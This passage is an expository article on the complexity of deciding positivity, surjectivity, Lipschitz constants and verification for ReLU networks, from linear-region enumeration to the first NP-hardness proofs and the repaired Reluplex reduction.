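# The computational hardness of deciding positivity, surjectivity and Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks

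## ReLU networks, the questions asked of them, and how hardness is measured

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", the function max(0, z). Such networks are among the most common models in machine learning. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) lists autonomous vehicles and collision avoidance for drones among the safety-critical systems that rely on neural networks. Such uses are a reason to want exact answers about a network once its weights are fixed, including whether its output can ever be positive, whether every real number occurs as an output, and how quickly the output can change as the input changes.

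A ReLU network computes a function that is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the input space, so a program can answer all three questions by listing the pieces and inspecting them one at a time. But the number of pieces grows so fast with the number of inputs and layers that the list soon becomes too long to finish. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time they require, studies whether a faster method could avoid the list. Most of its negative results show that no fast method exists if a widely held conjecture is true.

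### The network and its linear regions

A ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b sends an input vector x to max(0, Wx + b), where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. Stack m such layers, φ₁ to φ_m, and finish with an output layer that has weights and a bias but no maximum. With d inputs and one output, the network computes

f(x) = W · φ_m(… φ₂(φ₁(x)) …) + b.

This is an ℓ-layer ReLU network with ℓ = m + 1. The count includes the output layer, so a 2-layer network has exactly one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) counts layers this way, but conventions and notation vary between papers. The width n is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. The weights and biases are rational numbers written in binary, and N is the number of bits needed to write down the whole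 problem instance. In binary, a weight can be exponentially larger than the number of bits used to write it. The integer 1,000, for example, takes only 10 bits. A procedure that steps through every integer up to the size of a weight therefore does not run in time polynomial in N.

For a given input, each hidden neuron is either active, meaning that its weighted sum plus bias is positive, or inactive. The list of active neurons is the input's activation pattern. For all inputs with the same pattern, a given ReLU either always passes its argument through or always outputs zero, so the network computes a composition of affine maps (linear maps plus constants), which is itself affine. These inputs satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so apart from some boundary points they form a polyhedron, a set with finitely many flat sides. A linear region is such a set with full dimension, meaning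 positive area in the plane or positive volume in space.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in published work and showed that the resulting region counts always fall in the same order. The largest count includes activation patterns that occur only on lower-dimensional subsets of the input space. The smallest treats all inputs where the function follows the same affine formula as one region, even if they are far apart. Counting only full-dimensional activation patterns gives the second-largest count. This definition suits algorithms because a program can identify the regions directly from which neurons are active.

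Two small functions show how this works. The first is a tent,

t(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2),

which a 2-layer network computes with one input and three hidden neurons. For x ≤ 0 no neuron is active and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the neuron max(0, x) is active, and the output is x. Past 1 the middle neuron switches on and the output becomes x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which falls back to 0 at x = 2. From there on all three neurons are active and their contributions cancel: 2 − x + x − 2 = 0. That makes four linear regions. A count by affine formula would give three, since the flat pieces on the far left and far right both follow the formula "zero".

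The other example is s(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|. Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), one hidden layer with four neurons is enough to compute s, and four is the minimum for one hidden layer. The linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane. Further activation patterns occur on the axes, where some of the sums are exactly zero, bringing the total to nine patterns.

### The decision problems

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question together with the set of instances it applies to. Here an instance is a network, given as a list of weights and biases, sometimes with extra data.

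- **Positivity.** Is there an input x with f(x) > 0?
- **Surjectivity.** Is there, for every real number y, an input x with f(x) = y?
- **L_p-Lipschitz constant.** For a number L that comes with the instance, is the L_p-Lipschitz constant of f at least L?
- **Verification.** For polyhedra P and Q that come with the instance, does f(x) lie in Q for every x in P? In symbols: is f(P) ⊆ Q?

Verification is the problem closest to engineering practice. P might be the set of sensor readings within some tolerance of a nominal reading, and Q the set of acceptable commands. Positivity is a verification task with the answer reversed. If P is the whole input space and Q is the half-line (−∞, 0], then f(P) ⊆ Q means that the output never exceeds zero, which fails exactly when some input gives a positive output. Other thresholds can be handled by shifting the output. For example, we can check that the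 output never exceeds 5 by subtracting 5 from the bias of the output layer and checking against zero. The answer to the positivity question is yes for the tent, since t(1) = 1, and for s, since s(1, 0) = 1.

The 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues poses the 2-layer positivity problem for networks without biases, whereas the 2026 paper allows biases. Surjectivity is also easier to handle without biases. Since max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z) for every λ ≥ 0, a bias-free network f satisfies f(λx) = λf(x), which means it is positively homogeneous. Scaling a single positive output therefore gives every positive number, and scaling a single negative output gives every negative number. So a bias-free network is surjective exactly when it takes both positive and negative values.

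For a network f with biases, let f₀ be the same network with all biases set to zero. Froese and colleagues proved that f is surjective exactly when f₀ is. This follows because removing the biases changes the output by at most a fixed amount, however large the input. So f is unbounded above exactly when f₀ is, and likewise below, and a continuous function on the whole space that is unbounded in both directions takes every real value. Surjectivity therefore reduces to two positivity questions, one about f₀ and one about −f₀. Removing the biases from the tent leaves max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x), which is zero everywhere, so the tent is not surjective; its outputs fill only the interval from 0 to 1. The function s has no biases, and s(1, 0) = 1 while s(0, 1) = −1, so s is surjective.

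### Lipschitz constants and robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures how steeply it can change, which depends on how we measure distance between inputs. The L_p-norm of a vector v is (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p). This is the Euclidean length for p = 2 and the sum of the entries' absolute values for p = 1. For p = ∞, the norm is defined as the largest absolute value. The L_p-Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio of |f(x) − f(y)| to the L_p-norm of x − y over all pairs of distinct inputs.

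On each linear region of a ReLU network, f has a single gradient a, and a move by h inside the region changes the output by the inner product of a and h. For p ≥ 1, the greatest change per unit of L_p-distance is the dual norm of a, which is the L_q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. A straight line between two distant inputs may cross many regions, but the change per unit of distance along it cannot exceed the largest dual norm among those regions. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest dual norm of a gradient over all regions. The tent has slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The gradients of s are (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), one for each quadrant, and all have Euclidean length √2, so its L_2-Lipschitz constant is √2. With p = ∞ the constant is 2, and with p = 1 it is 1. A number such as √2 has no finite binary expansion, which is why Froese and colleagues assume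 a subroutine that compares the norm of a vector with L in polynomial time.

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant certifies robustness. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when f(x) > 0, and f(x) = m for some m > 0. If the Lipschitz constant is at most L, a perturbation of size r lowers the output by at most L·r, so every perturbation smaller than m/L leaves the decision unchanged. For s at the point (3, 1), where the output is 2, the guaranteed radius is 2/√2 = √2. This radius is exact, because the nearest point with output zero is (2, 2), at distance √2. In general, the guaranteed radius can be smaller than the true one, because the constant describes the steepest region anywhere, which may be far from the input. A large constant therefore does not show that any particular input is fragile. The certificate comes from a "no" to the question of whether the constant is at least L, just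 as safety comes from a "no" to positivity.

### NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory counts an algorithm as efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the instance. P is the class of decision problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of decision problems for which every yes-instance has a short proof, called a certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Positivity is in NP because if some input has a positive output, then so does some input with a binary description of polynomial length, and running the network on that input confirms the answer.

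The opposite claim, that the output never exceeds zero, has no such obvious short proof, since a complete proof seems to have to cover every region. However, any input with a positive output is a short refutation. Problems whose no-answers have short proofs form the class coNP, and a problem is in coNP exactly when its complement, the same question with yes and no exchanged, is in NP. A deterministic algorithm that decides positivity also decides whether the output never exceeds zero, with its answer flipped. Every lower bound on the running time for positivity therefore also applies to that verification task.

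Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. A proof that a network problem is hard therefore starts from another problem known to be hard and translates its instances into networks. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a Boolean formula. The formula consists of clauses joined by AND, and each clause is an OR of three variables or negated variables. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, P would equal NP, which few researchers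 believe.

### Small parameters

NP-hardness concerns the instance as a whole, and the hard instances may all be large in every respect. For example, Clique is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph with n nodes contains k pairwise adjacent nodes, where k is part of the input. For k = 3, a program only has to test every triple of nodes. For n = 1,000 that means about 166 million triples, which is a trivial amount of work. The textbook reduction from 3-SAT turns a formula with m clauses into a Clique instance with k = m. Because k grows with the formula, the proof does not show that finding cliques of a fixed size, such as 3 or 10, is hard.

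An NP-hardness proof for a network problem may construct networks with more and more inputs, so it doesn't show whether the problem is hard for a controller with 10 inputs. Answering that requires an analysis of running time that treats the number of inputs separately from the size of the network. *Parameterized Algorithms*, by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, describes this kind of analysis, in which running time depends on one or more parameters of the instance as well as on its size. For ReLU networks, the natural parameters are the input dimension d and the number of layers ℓ.

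A problem with parameter k is in the class XP if it has a polynomial-time algorithm for each fixed k, where the exponent of the polynomial may grow with k. Clique is in XP because testing every set of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes around n^k time. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time g(k) times a polynomial in the instance size, where g may be any function but the exponent of the polynomial does not depend on k.

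For d = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^d·n steps needs 1,024,000 steps, while one that takes n^d steps needs 10^30. At a billion steps per second, the first takes about a millisecond and the second some 30 trillion years. Doubling n doubles the first running time and multiplies the second by 1,024. Both algorithms run in polynomial time for fixed d, so that property alone does not make an algorithm practical. An FPT algorithm can also be slow, since g can be huge. For example, Froese and colleagues found an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Its running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. At d = 10 the factor (d + 1)^d is already about 26 billion, though it does not grow with the width of the layer.

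Two NP-complete problems can behave quite differently here, as Vertex Cover and Clique show. Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether k nodes suffice to touch every edge of a graph. A search algorithm can take any edge that no chosen node touches and try adding each of its two ends, since at least one must be in the cover. Each branch stops after at most k choices, so the search has at most 2^k branches, and Vertex Cover is FPT. No similar algorithm is known for Clique.

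### Parameterised reductions and the W-hierarchy

Showing that a problem is probably not FPT requires parameterised reductions. Such a reduction translates an instance with parameter k into an instance with parameter k′ and the same answer. It may take time g(k) times a polynomial in the instance size, and k′ must be at most some function of k alone.

Many ordinary reductions break this last rule. A set of nodes is independent if no two of them are adjacent. Swapping edges and non-edges in a graph turns cliques into independent sets of the same size, so the reduction from Clique to Independent Set has k′ = k and satisfies the rule. The polynomial-time reduction from Independent Set to Vertex Cover breaks it. A set of nodes is independent exactly when all the other nodes form a vertex cover, so k′ = n − k, which depends on n. This reduction therefore cannot be used to turn the fast algorithm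 for Vertex Cover into one for Independent Set or Clique.

Parameterised hardness is measured using Weighted Circuit Satisfiability, a problem about networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a single output, called Boolean circuits. Given a circuit and a number k, the problem is to decide whether setting exactly k of the circuit's inputs to true can make the output true. A gate is large if it has three or more incoming wires, and the weft of a circuit is the greatest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. The class W[t] contains every problem that has a parameterised reduction to Weighted Circuit Satisfiability on circuits of weft t and some constant depth. W[P] is defined the same way, but without any restriction on the circuits.

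Clique can be checked by a circuit of weft 1. The circuit has one input per node, which is true if the node is in the clique. For every pair of non-adjacent nodes, a few small gates check that the two are not both chosen, and one large AND gate combines these checks. Dominating Set asks for k nodes such that every other node is adjacent to at least one of them. Each node needs an OR over itself and all its neighbours, which may be a large gate, and a large AND then combines the results, so this circuit has weft 2. In this sense, each level of the hierarchy allows one more alternation between "for all" and "for some".

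The classes form a chain, FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP. FPT and XP provably differ, so at least one of these inclusions is strict, and most researchers believe that all of them are. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] has a parameterised reduction to it. Clique is W[1]-hard with respect to k, so if it were FPT, every problem in W[1] would be too. The same holds for any network problem to which Clique has a parameterised reduction.

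### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

W[1]-hardness makes an FPT algorithm unlikely, but it doesn't rule out improving a running time of n^d to n^√d, which at d = 100 would lower the exponent from 100 to 10. To rule out such improvements as well, researchers assume a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Trying every assignment solves 3-SAT with n variables in roughly 2^n steps. The ETH states that no algorithm solves it in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) stands for any function that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. An algorithm that runs in 2^√n time would therefore refute the ETH, but one that runs in 1.3^n time would not. The ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, which in turn implies that P and NP differ.

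In return, the ETH gives lower bounds on exponents. If it holds, no algorithm solves Clique in g(k)·n^o(k) time for any function g. This rules out an exponent of √k but not k/2, because the bound ignores constant factors in the exponent. Up to such factors, testing all sets of k nodes is optimal.

A parameterised reduction transfers this bound to other problems, but the strength of the resulting bound depends on how the parameter grows. Suppose a reduction turns a graph with n nodes and a clique size k into a network with d inputs whose description has length polynomial in n. If d is proportional to k, an algorithm that solves the network problem in g(d)·N^o(d) time would break the bound for Clique, so no such algorithm exists under the ETH. If d grows like k², the same argument excludes only N^o(√d), and an algorithm with exponent √d remains possible. Froese and colleagues say the key difficulty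 of their construction is keeping the input dimension linear in the clique size, which ordinary NP-hardness proofs do not require.

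## Enumerating linear regions: the baseline algorithm and its cost

The time it takes to list a network's linear regions is the baseline for the later hardness results. This time depends on how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut a d-dimensional space into.

### Cells of a hyperplane arrangement

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive where its weighted sum plus bias equals zero. These points form a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and in general a hyperplane, which is a flat set of dimension d − 1 for d inputs. The layer's hyperplanes form an arrangement that cuts the input space into cells. No neuron switches inside a cell, so the cells are the linear regions of a 2-layer network, apart from boundary points.

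We can bound the number of cells by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. Take ten lines in the plane. The tenth line crosses the other nine in at most nine points, which divide it into at most ten pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two. The tenth line therefore adds at most ten cells, the ninth at most nine, and so on, for a total of at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. In higher dimensions, the pieces of the new hyperplane are themselves cells of an arrangement one dimension lower. If r(n, d) is the largest possible number of cells, then

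r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

With r(0, d) = r(n, 0) = 1 as the starting values, this gives

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of n. The bound already appears in work by Ludwig Schläfli published in 1901. Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 memoir *Facing up to arrangements* gave an exact count for every arrangement, including those with parallel hyperplanes or with many hyperplanes through one point.

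For n = 100 and d = 10 the bound is about 1.9 × 10^13, so only a tiny fraction of the 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, combinations of active and inactive neurons can belong to a cell. For fixed d the number of cells grows like n^d, not like 2^n. An enumeration algorithm has to find the combinations that occur without trying all the others. Edelsbrunner, O'Rourke and Seidel showed in 1986 how to do this in O(n^d) time for fixed d, which is optimal in the worst case because the list itself can be that long.

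### Splitting the regions layer by layer

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives inputs that are only piecewise linear, so it usually switches along a bent surface rather than a hyperplane. But inside a single region of the first layer, its preactivation (the weighted sum plus bias, before the maximum with zero) is affine, so it switches along a hyperplane. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues relies on this and works through the hidden layers in order.

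For every region found so far, the algorithm stores the inequalities that describe the region and the affine map from the network's input to the preactivations of the next layer. At the start there is one region, the whole input space, with the map W₁x + b₁. For the k-th hidden layer, the algorithm takes each stored region R with its map Ax + a and does the following:

1. It lists the cells of the arrangement formed by the hyperplanes on which one coordinate of Ax + a is zero. Each cell corresponds to a set I of active neurons.
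2. For each I, it adds new inequalities to those of R. The coordinates of Ax + a in I must be at least zero and the others at most zero.
3. It tests whether the resulting polyhedron has full dimension, and discards it if not.
4. If the polyhedron passes, the algorithm stores it with a new affine map. To get this map, it replaces the rows of A and a outside I by zeros, multiplies by W_(k+1) and adds b_(k+1).

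The test in step 3 is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and can be solved in polynomial time. It can maximise a margin t, capped at 1, by which a point satisfies every inequality that depends on x. The polyhedron has full dimension exactly when the maximum t is positive. The test is necessary because the hyperplanes in step 1 extend through the whole space but the map Ax + a is valid only in R, so some cells lie outside R or only touch its boundary.

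After the last hidden layer, the map stored for each region is the network's output on that region. The algorithm finds every full-dimensional region because each one lies inside a region from the previous round and inside one cell of the arrangement within that earlier region.

As a small example, let t be the tent function from the previous section, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes t(2t(x)). In the first round, the algorithm finds the four regions of the tent. On the region from 0 to 1, the preactivations of the second layer are 2x, 2x − 1 and 2x − 2, which vanish at 0, 1/2 and 1. These three points cut the line into four cells, of which only two overlap the region in more than a point. The region from 1 to 2 also splits in two. On the two outer regions the preactivations are constant,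 so neither splits. The algorithm therefore finds six regions in total, and the graph of t(2t(x)) has two peaks.

Doubling the output and feeding it into another tent function doubles the number of teeth again. With k hidden layers there are 2^k + 2 regions, so depth alone can make the list long even when the network has a single input. With 20 hidden layers and 60 neurons, the network has 1,048,578 regions.

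### The running time

Each layer has at most n neurons, so it splits every existing region into O(n^d) parts at most. One hidden layer gives O(n^d) regions, two give O(n^(2d)), and k give O(n^(kd)). In round k the algorithm processes O(n^((k−1)d)) regions and lists O(n^d) cells for each, with a polynomial amount of work per cell, which comes to n^(kd)·poly(N). The last round has k = ℓ − 1 and dominates the total, so the running time is

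n^((ℓ−1)d)·poly(N).

The work per cell stays polynomial only if the stored coefficients do not take too many bits. The coefficients can become large, since the slope of the teeth in the example doubles with every layer, but a number of size 2^k takes only about k bits. Stargalla and colleagues proved a bound on the coefficients' bit length for all networks. If m is the larger of n and d, and every numerator and denominator in the network's weights and biases takes at most b bits, then every coefficient of every affine piece takes at most 4ℓ(m + 1)²·b bits.

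The table below shows the upper bound on the number of regions that follows from applying r(n, d) once per hidden layer.

| Width n | Inputs d | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3,136 | 175,616 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,051 | 2.6 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^39 |

A program that handles a thousand regions per second would need about 600 years to handle 1.9 × 10^13 regions. These are worst-case figures, and a given network can have far fewer regions. For the double tent, the same bound is 4 · 4 = 16, but the actual number of regions is six.

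### Reading the answers off the list

Suppose the algorithm has listed the regions, and f(x) = a_C·x + b_C on each region C. The closed regions cover the input space, so a property that holds on each of them holds for every input.

For verification, let P be the polyhedron of allowed inputs and Q the polyhedron of acceptable outputs. For each region C and each inequality that defines Q, a linear program finds the input in C ∩ P that violates the inequality most or, if none violates it, comes closest to doing so. If no program finds a violation, then f(P) ⊆ Q. Otherwise, the violating solution is an input with an unacceptable output. Deciding positivity takes one program per region, which maximises a_C·x + b_C over C. The function f takes a positive value if any maximum is above zero or if f is unbounded above on some region. The same programs find the maximum of f over a polyhedron, if it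 exists, and show whether the network computes the zero function.

For surjectivity, the algorithm runs the positivity test twice, on the bias-free network f₀ and on −f₀.

Once the list is complete, computing the Lipschitz constant requires no linear programs. For p ≥ 1, the constant equals Λ, the largest dual norm ‖a_C‖_q of the gradient on any region C. Froese and colleagues include a short proof of this formula. From an interior point of any region C, a small step in the steepest direction changes the output by ‖a_C‖_q per unit of distance, so the constant is at least Λ.

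To see that it is at most Λ, take two distinct inputs x and y and let h = y − x. The segment from x to y passes through finitely many regions. Cut it at the fractions 0 = s₀ < s₁ < … < s_k = 1, so that the j-th piece lies in a single region C_j. Then

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ Σ (s_j − s_(j−1))·|a_(C_j)·h| ≤ Σ (s_j − s_(j−1))·Λ·‖h‖_p = Λ·‖h‖_p.

The last step holds because the fractions add up to 1, so no pair of inputs has a ratio above Λ. Froese and colleagues also cover values of p between 0 and 1, for which the L_p formula does not define a norm. For these values, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of any gradient entry.

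The first half of the proof needs regions with an interior, which is one reason for the dimension test in the algorithm. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂),

which equals max(x₁, −x₂). Its gradients are (1, 0) and (0, −1), so its L_2-Lipschitz constant is 1. On the half-line x₁ > 0, x₂ = 0, however, only the first neuron is active, and the formula for that activation pattern is x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (1, 1), with Euclidean length √2. A program that included this pattern would report a constant that is too large.

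### What the exponent depends on

The exponent of n in the running time n^((ℓ−1)d)·poly(N) depends only on the number of layers ℓ and the input dimension d. All of these problems are therefore in XP for the combined parameter ℓd, and in XP for d alone when ℓ is fixed. The bound does not show that they are fixed-parameter tractable, because d remains in the exponent, and hardness results from 2025 onwards show that the exponent cannot be lowered much if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

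Using the total number of hidden neurons, s, as the parameter gives a better bound. An algorithm can try all 2^s activation patterns and use linear programs to find which of them belong to full-dimensional regions, so the problems are fixed-parameter tractable in s. A network with 20 hidden neurons has about a million patterns to try, however many inputs and layers it has. But s is large in most networks of interest, so this helps only with very small ones.

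For some architectures, the exponent does not depend on the number of layers. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, studied 2-layer networks and a deeper type, the two-level lattice network. A lattice network with one output starts from a list of affine functions, takes the minimum over each of several subsets of the list, and outputs the largest of these minima. Ferlez and Shoukry divided the input space into cells using the hyperplanes on which two of the affine functions are equal. Within a cell the order of the functions is fixed, so the network always outputs the same function from the list. With r functions of d inputs, there are at most r(r − 1)/2 hyperplanes and O(r^(2d)) cells, however many layers compute the minima and maxima. For 20 functions of two inputs, there are at most 18,146 cells.

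Solving one linear program for each cell and each output inequality then answers the verification question. For a fixed input dimension and fixed polyhedra P and Q, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons, but it is exponential in the input dimension. Ferlez and Shoukry also adapted the linear programs to networks that control linear dynamical systems, where the task is to check that the system cannot leave a set of safe states. Their experiments showed the expected polynomial growth in running time.

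The polynomial-time result for verifying lattice networks concerns the size of the network, not the complexity of the function it computes. A lattice network stores each distinct affine function separately, so one equivalent to the 60-neuron network with repeated tents would need to list more than a million functions. Verification time would then be polynomial in that much larger number. Lattice networks do save space when the same affine function applies on many separate regions, since they store it only once.

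### Training is hard already in two dimensions

Enumeration works because the known weights determine the hyperplanes. Training is the reverse problem of finding weights that fit given data. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a 2-layer network with k hidden neurons can fit a list of data points to within a given training error, even when the points lie in the plane and the target error is zero. Positivity is in XP for the input dimension, but this result implies that training is not, unless P equals NP.

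Froese and Hertrich's reduction starts from a variant of 3-SAT in which every clause must have exactly one true variable. It uses functions that are zero except on a straight stripe in the plane, where they rise to 1, stay level and fall back to 0. Four neurons are enough to produce one stripe. Froese and Hertrich placed data points so that any function that fits them with only four break lines must be a stripe with one of a few permitted slopes. The stripe's direction therefore encodes a discrete choice. More neurons allow more of these choices while the input stays two-dimensional, so the problem can be hard even in the plane.

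The best exact algorithm cited, by Arora and colleagues, takes time proportional to 2^k·M^(dk) for M data points, up to a polynomial factor. The number of neurons, k, appears in the exponent, whereas in the enumeration algorithm for positivity it appears only in the base.

### Counting the regions is itself hard

Even predicting how many regions a verification program will have to list is intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues showed that computing the exact number of regions of a 2-layer network is #P-hard under all six definitions in use. The class #P consists of problems of counting the certificates of an instance, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would imply that P equals NP.

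The proof uses an earlier result by Nathan Linial that counting the cells of an arrangement is #P-complete, even if all hyperplanes pass through the origin. Given such an arrangement, choose a point x* inside one of its cells, and for each hyperplane choose a normal vector w_i with w_i·x* > 0. The network

f(x) = max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_n·x)

then has one region per cell. Two different cells never share a gradient, so even the definitions that merge regions with the same affine formula give the same count. To see this, let I and I′ be the sets of active neurons in the two cells, and suppose that their gradients agree. Then the w_i that are only in I have the same sum as those only in I′. But at a point y inside the first cell, the first sum has a positive inner product with y (or is empty) and the second has a negative one (or is empty), and at least one of the sets is non-empty. So the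 two sums cannot be equal.

With two hidden layers, a much simpler question becomes hard under the four definitions that depend only on the computed function: is there more than one region? Wang had shown in 2022 that this is NP-hard for networks whose depth grows logarithmically with the input dimension. To reach two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues translated a Boolean formula with d variables into a network with d inputs,

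f(x) = max(0, ε − D(x) − V(x)), where ε = 1/(d + 1).

Here D(x) is the sum of each coordinate's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. V(x) is the sum of one penalty per clause, max(0, 1 − the sum of the clause's literals), where a variable counts as x_j and its negation as 1 − x_j. The first hidden layer computes D and V, and the second computes the outer maximum. At a 0/1 point that satisfies the formula, D and V are zero, so the output is ε. If some coordinate is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, D alone makes the output zero. Every other input is within ε of a single 0/1 point in every coordinate. If that point violates a clause, the clause has at most d literals and each contributes at most ε, so the penalty is at least 1 − dε = ε and the output is again zero. An unsatisfiable formula therefore gives the zero function, which has one region, and a satisfiable formula gives a function with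 at least two.

Stargalla and colleagues built networks with three hidden layers in which each satisfying assignment creates 2^d separate regions. A polynomial-time algorithm that estimated the number of regions to within a factor of 2^d would therefore decide satisfiability. Whether a good approximation exists for one hidden layer is an open question. They also showed that a program can count activation patterns in polynomial memory by going through all 2^s candidates and keeping only a counter, though this takes exponential time.

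Positivity can be easy to decide even when a network has many regions. Suppose a network has d inputs and one neuron max(0, x_i − x_j) for every pair i < j, and its output is the sum of these neurons. Each region corresponds to one ordering of the inputs by size, so there are d! regions. With ten inputs, the network has 45 neurons and 3,628,800 regions. Yet deciding positivity is trivial, since any input with x₁ > x₂ gives a positive output.

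## 2017 to 2021: the first NP-hardness proofs

Enumeration is slow, but another method might answer a question about a network without visiting its regions. The first evidence that no method is fast on every network came from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a verification tool. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method for linear programs to constraints of the form y = max(0, x). They used their algorithm to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. In an appendix, they argued that the underlying problem is NP-complete.

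Given a network, possibly with several outputs, and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether some permitted input gives outputs that satisfy all the output constraints. Later papers call this problem reachability. If the output constraints describe dangerous outputs, a yes answer means the network can fail.

### From a formula to a network

Katz and colleagues reduced 3-SAT to reachability. Their network has one input per variable. Suppose for now that every input is either 0 (false) or 1 (true). Three small building blocks, called gadgets, then evaluate the formula:

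- **Negation.** The gadget computes 1 − x.
- **Clause.** For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, each a variable or a negated variable, the gadget computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).
- **Conjunction.** The gadget adds up the values of all m clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum y to equal m.

The clause gadget gives 0 if all three literals are false. If at least one is true, the maximum is zero and the gadget gives 1. So y is the number of satisfied clauses.

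For example, the assignment (1, 0, 0, 0) satisfies the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄), where ∨ means OR, ∧ means AND and ¬ means NOT. Each clause has exactly one true literal, so each clause gadget outputs 1 and y = 3. For the assignment (1, 0, 1, 0), the clauses have 2, 0 and 2 true literals. The gadgets output 1, 0 and 1, so y = 2, which violates the output constraint. Without the ReLU in the clause gadget, the network would only add up true literals, giving 4 for this failed assignment and 3 for the satisfying one.

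### Forcing real inputs to 0 or 1

A network accepts any real numbers as inputs, and linear constraints cannot restrict them to 0 and 1. Any set of linear inequalities that permits both x = 0 and x = 1 also permits x = 1/2. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted each input to the interval [0, 1] and added a further gadget for each variable,

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. They required its output to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or 1.

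Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the claim is false. The gadget gives ε at x = 0 and at x = 1, and it gives 0 everywhere between ε and 1 − ε. Its output therefore stays between 0 and ε on the whole interval, and the constraint excludes nothing. If every input is 1/2, then every literal equals 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 3/2, every clause gadget gives 1, and y = m. All constraints then hold for any formula, so the published reduction turns unsatisfiable formulas into yes-instances too.

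Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty gadget with

b(x) = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2 = |x − 1/2| − 1/2

and required b(x) = 0. This holds at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else on the real line, so the repaired proof needs no restriction on the inputs. Apart from the constant −1/2, b is the old gadget with ε = 1/2. The decisive change is in the constraint, which now demands the value that the gadget takes at 0 and 1 instead of a range that includes the values in between.

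Sälzer and Lange criticised a 2018 proof by Ruan and colleagues for a related reason. That proof uses the sign of a real number as a truth value, but adding the same number to two negative numbers can give results with different signs. For example, adding 2 to −3 gives −1, while adding 2 to −1 gives 1. They report that Katz's group repaired its gadget in a slightly different way in a 2021 extended version of the *Reluplex* paper.

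NP-completeness also requires a proof that reachability is in NP, and the 2017 argument for this had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the input vector as the certificate but did not show that a suitable vector with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, linear programming can be used to check in polynomial time whether any input produces it and satisfies the input and output constraints.

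The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also closed the original gap. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with a polynomially long description, so the input vector is a valid certificate after all.

### One output, or three weights

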